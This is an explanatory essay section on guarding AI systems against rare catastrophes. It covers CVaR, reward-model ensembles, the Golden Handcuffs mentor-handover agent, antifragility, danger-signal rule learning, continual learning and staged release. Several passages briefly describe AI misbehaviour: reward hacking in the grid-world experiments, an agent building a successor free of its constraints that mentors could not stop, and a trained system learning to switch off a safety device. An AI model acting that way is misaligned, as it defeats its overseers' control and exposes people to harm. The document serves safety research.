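The chosen fraction controls how conservative CVaR is. If B's disaster happened only once in a million times, its worst 1% of outcomes would average 11.9, and CVaR would favor B, while the worst-case objective would still reject it. But when a disaster is more common than the chosen fraction, CVaR gives the same result as the worst-case objective. Skipping the machine's safety check carries a 2% risk of losing 1,000, so the worst 1% of unchecked runs are all failures. An agent maximizing CVaR would therefore give up as much as 1,000 in reward for a check that prevents an average loss of 20.

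For chatbots, whether CVaR helps also depends on what the reward measures. In the earlier medical example, answer A leaves out a drug warning and harms one reader in 10,000. If the reward model gives each answer a single score, that score averages the harm over all readers, so there are no separate bad outcomes for CVaR to weigh. If developers instead scored the outcome for each reader, the worst 1% of A's outcomes would average about −499 compared with B, and CVaR would choose B.

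Training on the worst results also needs many samples. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the worst 1% is only 10 answers. A failure that happens once in a million answers would appear in about one batch in 1,000, so developers would have to combine CVaR with a method that makes rare failures more common during training.

### Pessimism with several reward models

Another precaution is to distrust high scores when the reward model is uncertain. Developers can train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and use the lowest score that any of them gives an answer. Coste and colleagues proposed maximising this lowest score to reduce overoptimisation, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) cite their method in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

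Suppose evaluators have never judged a certain lethal answer, and each reward model has a 10% chance of scoring it highly by mistake. A system trained with one model has a 10% chance of learning to give that answer. If five models make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five score it highly is 1 in 100,000. But if they always make the same mistake, the chance stays at 10%.

Models trained on the same judgements tend to give different estimates where data are scarce and similar estimates where evaluators share an error. An ensemble can therefore reveal an estimation gap but not a perception gap. In the medical example, evaluators see answer A as 1 point better when it is 4 points worse. If five models each learned from 10,000 comparisons and made independent errors, the lowest estimate of A's lead would still be about 0.98 points.

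Using different evaluators would help more than adding models. If developers trained one member of the ensemble only on pharmacists' judgements, that model would score A about 4 points below B. Taking the lowest score would then favour B, even if the pharmacists were a small minority whose votes would have little effect on an average.

The drawback is that any group can veto a good answer. If each of five groups independently rejected 5% of good answers, together they would veto 23% of them. Developers still have to choose a group that recognises the danger, which they can't do for a disaster no one has imagined.

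### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's design makes an agent cautious without requiring anyone to have imagined the disaster. The real rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and believes it could lose a great deal.

Suppose L is 999, and an agent earning 0.9 per step considers a plan that would earn 1. The plan would raise its reward by 0.1, while the imagined loss would lower it by 999.9. For a single step, the plan is worth trying only if the agent thinks the chance of the loss is below one in 10,000.

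The agent is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It also has one or more mentors, which can be human operators or trusted AI systems.

At each step, the agent calculates the highest discounted average of future rewards it can expect. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

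If the agent assigns a probability q to receiving −L at every step from now on, its expected average reward is at most

1 − (L + 1) × q

A 0.2% probability is enough to lower this to −1 and trigger a call to a mentor when L = 999, and a probability of two in a million is enough when L is just under a million.

Unfamiliar events raise q because, for any event that a program can recognise, the agent considers the hypothesis that the world will behave normally until the event first happens and then produce losses forever. Past experience cannot refute this hypothesis if the event has never happened. The hypothesis gets less weight if recognising the event takes a longer program, but its weight is never zero. Under the rarity condition for S-black swans, by contrast, a possible event has no weight at all.

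#### The safety theorem

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

the agent will never cause the event through its own choice of action before a mentor has done so. C is a constant to which they give no value. If K + C were 20, L would have to be about a million, and each further bit would double it.

The agent becomes less cautious about an event as it happens more often. Under the theorem, the agent can cause the nth occurrence only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L / 2^(K + C). If that ratio is 1,000, mentors must have caused the event at least 36 times before the agent can cause it.

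The theorem holds whether or not the reward is correct. It covers every event with a short enough description, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues proposed a method in 2018 in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until an AI trained on those decisions can take over. The overseer has to recognise a catastrophic action, whereas a Golden Handcuffs mentor only has to know a safe one. A mechanic who always checks a machine out of habit would be a good mentor, even if they couldn't say what the check prevents.

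However, mentors can pass on a blind spot. If an operator acting as a mentor thinks failure is impossible and skips the check enough times, the agent becomes free to skip it too. Whether it does depends on the reward, which may come from people who also think failure is impossible.

The theorem is also more useful for preventing dangerous actions than delayed consequences. If mentors always run the check, skipping it is a new event, so the theorem can rule it out. But if a familiar action leads to an explosion, the explosion is the new event. The agent then hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down, but only after the damage has happened.

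#### What the caution costs

A second theorem shows that the agent eventually receives about as much reward as its best mentor would, or more. The agent's shortfall at each step is any amount by which its expected future reward falls below what it could expect by following the best mentor. Over T steps, the sum of the squared shortfalls grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3) × ln T, so the average squared shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that the real rewards are never negative and that the true environment is among those the agent considers.

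The guarantee takes an extremely long time to become useful. One term in the bound is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3), but the total is at most T anyway, because each squared shortfall is at most 1. With L = 999, that term alone is larger than T until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, so the bound is uninformative before then. Each additional bit in K doubles L and multiplies that number of steps by about 64. The agent could do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

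Mentors also have to do much of the work. At step t, the chance that a random takeover begins is t^(−1/3), and the takeover lasts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this implies the following shares:

| Step | Average gap between takeovers | Length of a takeover | Share of time under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99 steps | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 999 steps | 345 steps | 26% |
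| 1 trillion | 9,999 steps | 460 steps | 4% |

These figures exclude handovers made for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these handovers stays below a limit that does not depend on how long the agent runs but grows in proportion to L.

No computer can run the agent, because it would have to consider every possible program. An earlier version by Cohen and Hutter can be adapted to defend against events that a program can recognise quickly, but it is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate the design, but they report no experiments.

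The theorem also rules out good results that would require better performance than any mentor can achieve, just as it rules out disasters. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the new one.

### Can systems improve through failure?

Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks, as muscles do from exercise. Jin (2024) argues in *Preparing for Black Swans* that AI systems should have this property, as do Jin and Lee in later work. They propose that developers expose systems to controlled failures and use the results to prepare for larger ones.

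Jin defines antifragility through regret, which measures how much worse a system's decisions turn out than the best decisions in hindsight. In an antifragile system, regret grows more slowly than the amount of change in the environment. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of changes, it is 10 after 100 changes and 100 after 10,000. Regret per change falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but total regret still rises. An antifragile system by this definition can be worse off in a more volatile world, so the definition is weaker than Taleb's idea of gaining from disorder.

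Even this weaker property is impossible to guarantee in general. Jin cites proofs that if the best decision keeps changing unpredictably, no algorithm can make its regret grow more slowly than the changes. He replies that real environments usually have some structure a system can learn, such as gradual change or hidden causes, but concedes that assuming such structure could rule out the surprises the system is supposed to handle.

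Jin and Lee use a definition that fits the black-swan hypothesis better. They call a system antifragile if its average robustness gap falls as people update their picture of the world. The robustness gap is the true value lost by following the policy that looks best. For example, an operator who wrongly skips the machine's check loses 5 on average per run. If they correct their estimate of the risk after the first period, the gap drops to zero, so it averages 2.5 over two periods and 0.5 over ten.

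This definition measures improvement but places no limit on the first loss. If the original gap were 5 million, it would shrink in the same proportion and the system would count as equally antifragile. Some failures also leave no survivors to make the correction.

Jin acknowledges that learning from failure is dangerous where errors are irreversible. He recommends learning from recoverable failures in simulations and small trials, with ordinary safeguards still in place. He adds that natural disturbances may already provide plenty to learn from. Jin and Lee likewise describe antifragility as an addition to robustness and admit that avoiding every black swan is unrealistic.

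Learning from small failures limits the damage only if they give warning of large ones. Suppose people need to see 20 minor incidents before they recognise a hazard. If each incident has a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, there is an 82% chance that they will see all 20 without one. If each incident has a 20% chance, that probability falls to about 1%. If no minor incidents come before a disaster, people get no warning.

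### Learning rules from danger signals

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests a way for a system to learn from warnings instead of disasters. A language model plans a route through a small grid world, where it receives a visible reward, but a hidden score measures what the designer wants. After each step, the model learns only whether the action was dangerous. It then writes safety rules for itself, tries again and revises them.

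In one task, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. This earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a short detour earns 43 on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually learned to take the detour within three rounds of three attempts. Under one of the resulting rules, entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering it from the west was safe. People can read and correct such rules, which they can't easily do with a trained reward model.

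When the models saw the visible reward but no warnings, they kept pushing the box into the corner. In a boat race, reflecting on reward alone lowered Claude's typical hidden score from 20 to −10. The visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model seems to have reasoned badly rather than exploited a flaw in the reward, though Gallego calls the result reward hacking.

The results were less consistent in a task where a supervisor is sometimes absent. The safe route scores 41. Claude's median hidden score over three repetitions was 25, although the paper's text reports 41.

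False alarms did limited damage. When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, Claude's hidden scores averaged 85% of their level without false alarms, though the score fell to 41% in the task with the absent supervisor. Gallego didn't test missed dangers, which he expects to be more harmful. Missed dangers matter most for the black-swan hypothesis, because people don't warn about something they consider impossible.

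The warnings in these experiments came from the hidden score, so they were accurate unless Gallego added noise. In practice, people or monitoring software would have to provide them. Providing warnings may still be easier than writing the rules, since a person can flag an action as dangerous without being able to explain why.

The method treats every warning as a limit, whatever the visible reward. It therefore provides the kind of constraint on particular actions that Lee and colleagues recommend, without requiring an estimate of how severe a harm is. But because it treats a scratched floor and a death alike, it could give up a large benefit to avoid a small harm. The rules also cover only dangers that the model has encountered. If a warning came only after a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it in nine attempts would be less than 1%.

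### Learning after release

Developers usually stop training a system before they release it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that a system should keep learning after release if it still receives a useful reward signal. They say that no finite training period can prepare a system for everything it will meet, including black swans.

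Two companies have reported benefits from continual learning. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Releasing a model and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The company reported that with this method, Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft used continual learning to match drivers with passengers and reported more than $30 million in additional annual revenue.

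These signals measure ordinary success well, but they can miss rare harms. A programmer who accepts code with a hidden security flaw gives it the same reward as safe code, and more data from the same users won't correct this error.

A two-hour update cycle can also spread a new mistake quickly. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle covers about 33 million requests. If an update caused a serious failure once in a million requests, it would affect about 33 users before the next update, even if developers noticed the problem at once.

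A system that adapts quickly may also lose what it learned from rare disasters. Suppose the influence of past experience halves every 10,000 decisions, and a disaster happens about once in 100,000. After 100,000 decisions, a disaster has less than a thousandth of its original influence. Developers could prevent this by permanently storing records of severe failures and continuing to include them in training.

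### Fault tolerance and staged release

Fault tolerance means designing a system so that a mistake does limited damage. Jin and Lee recommend sandboxes, which isolate a system while it explores, and fallback modes, which take over when something looks wrong. They also suggest reviewing the system at regular intervals and letting it return to an earlier safe state.

A safety device on the machine shows how much this can help. Suppose the device has a 95% chance of reducing the cost of a failure from 1,000 to 50. The average loss from an unchecked run is then

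0.02 × (0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 1.95

instead of 20. That is less than the 15 it costs to check the machine, so skipping the check becomes the better choice on average. An operator who wrongly thinks failure is impossible now does the right thing, although their belief hasn't changed.

Someone who understands the risk still has to install a safety device. An operator who thinks failure is impossible would see it as a waste of money. The device has to be outside the system's control, because a system trained on that operator's judgements could learn to switch it off if doing so saved time.

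Staged release limits how many people a failure can reach. Lyft ran extensive trials of its matching system before introducing it worldwide. Suppose a chatbot causes one serious failure per week for every 100,000 users. If the company releases it to 1.2 billion people at once, it will cause about 12,000 failures in the first week. If the company starts with a million people, it will cause about 10, which may be enough to reveal the problem. A trial with 10,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of producing a failure in a week.

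The benefit of a staged release depends on how quickly people recognise the harm. If they need eight weeks, the stage with a million users produces about 80 failures. If they never recognise it, the trial looks successful and the company expands the release.

Staged release does little against the rarest disasters. A failure that happens once in a billion user-weeks has only a 0.1% chance of appearing during a week with a million users. Developers can still respond after the first cases if each failure harms one person, but if a single failure could kill thousands, they would have to prevent it by restricting what the system can do, because it could happen in even the smallest release.
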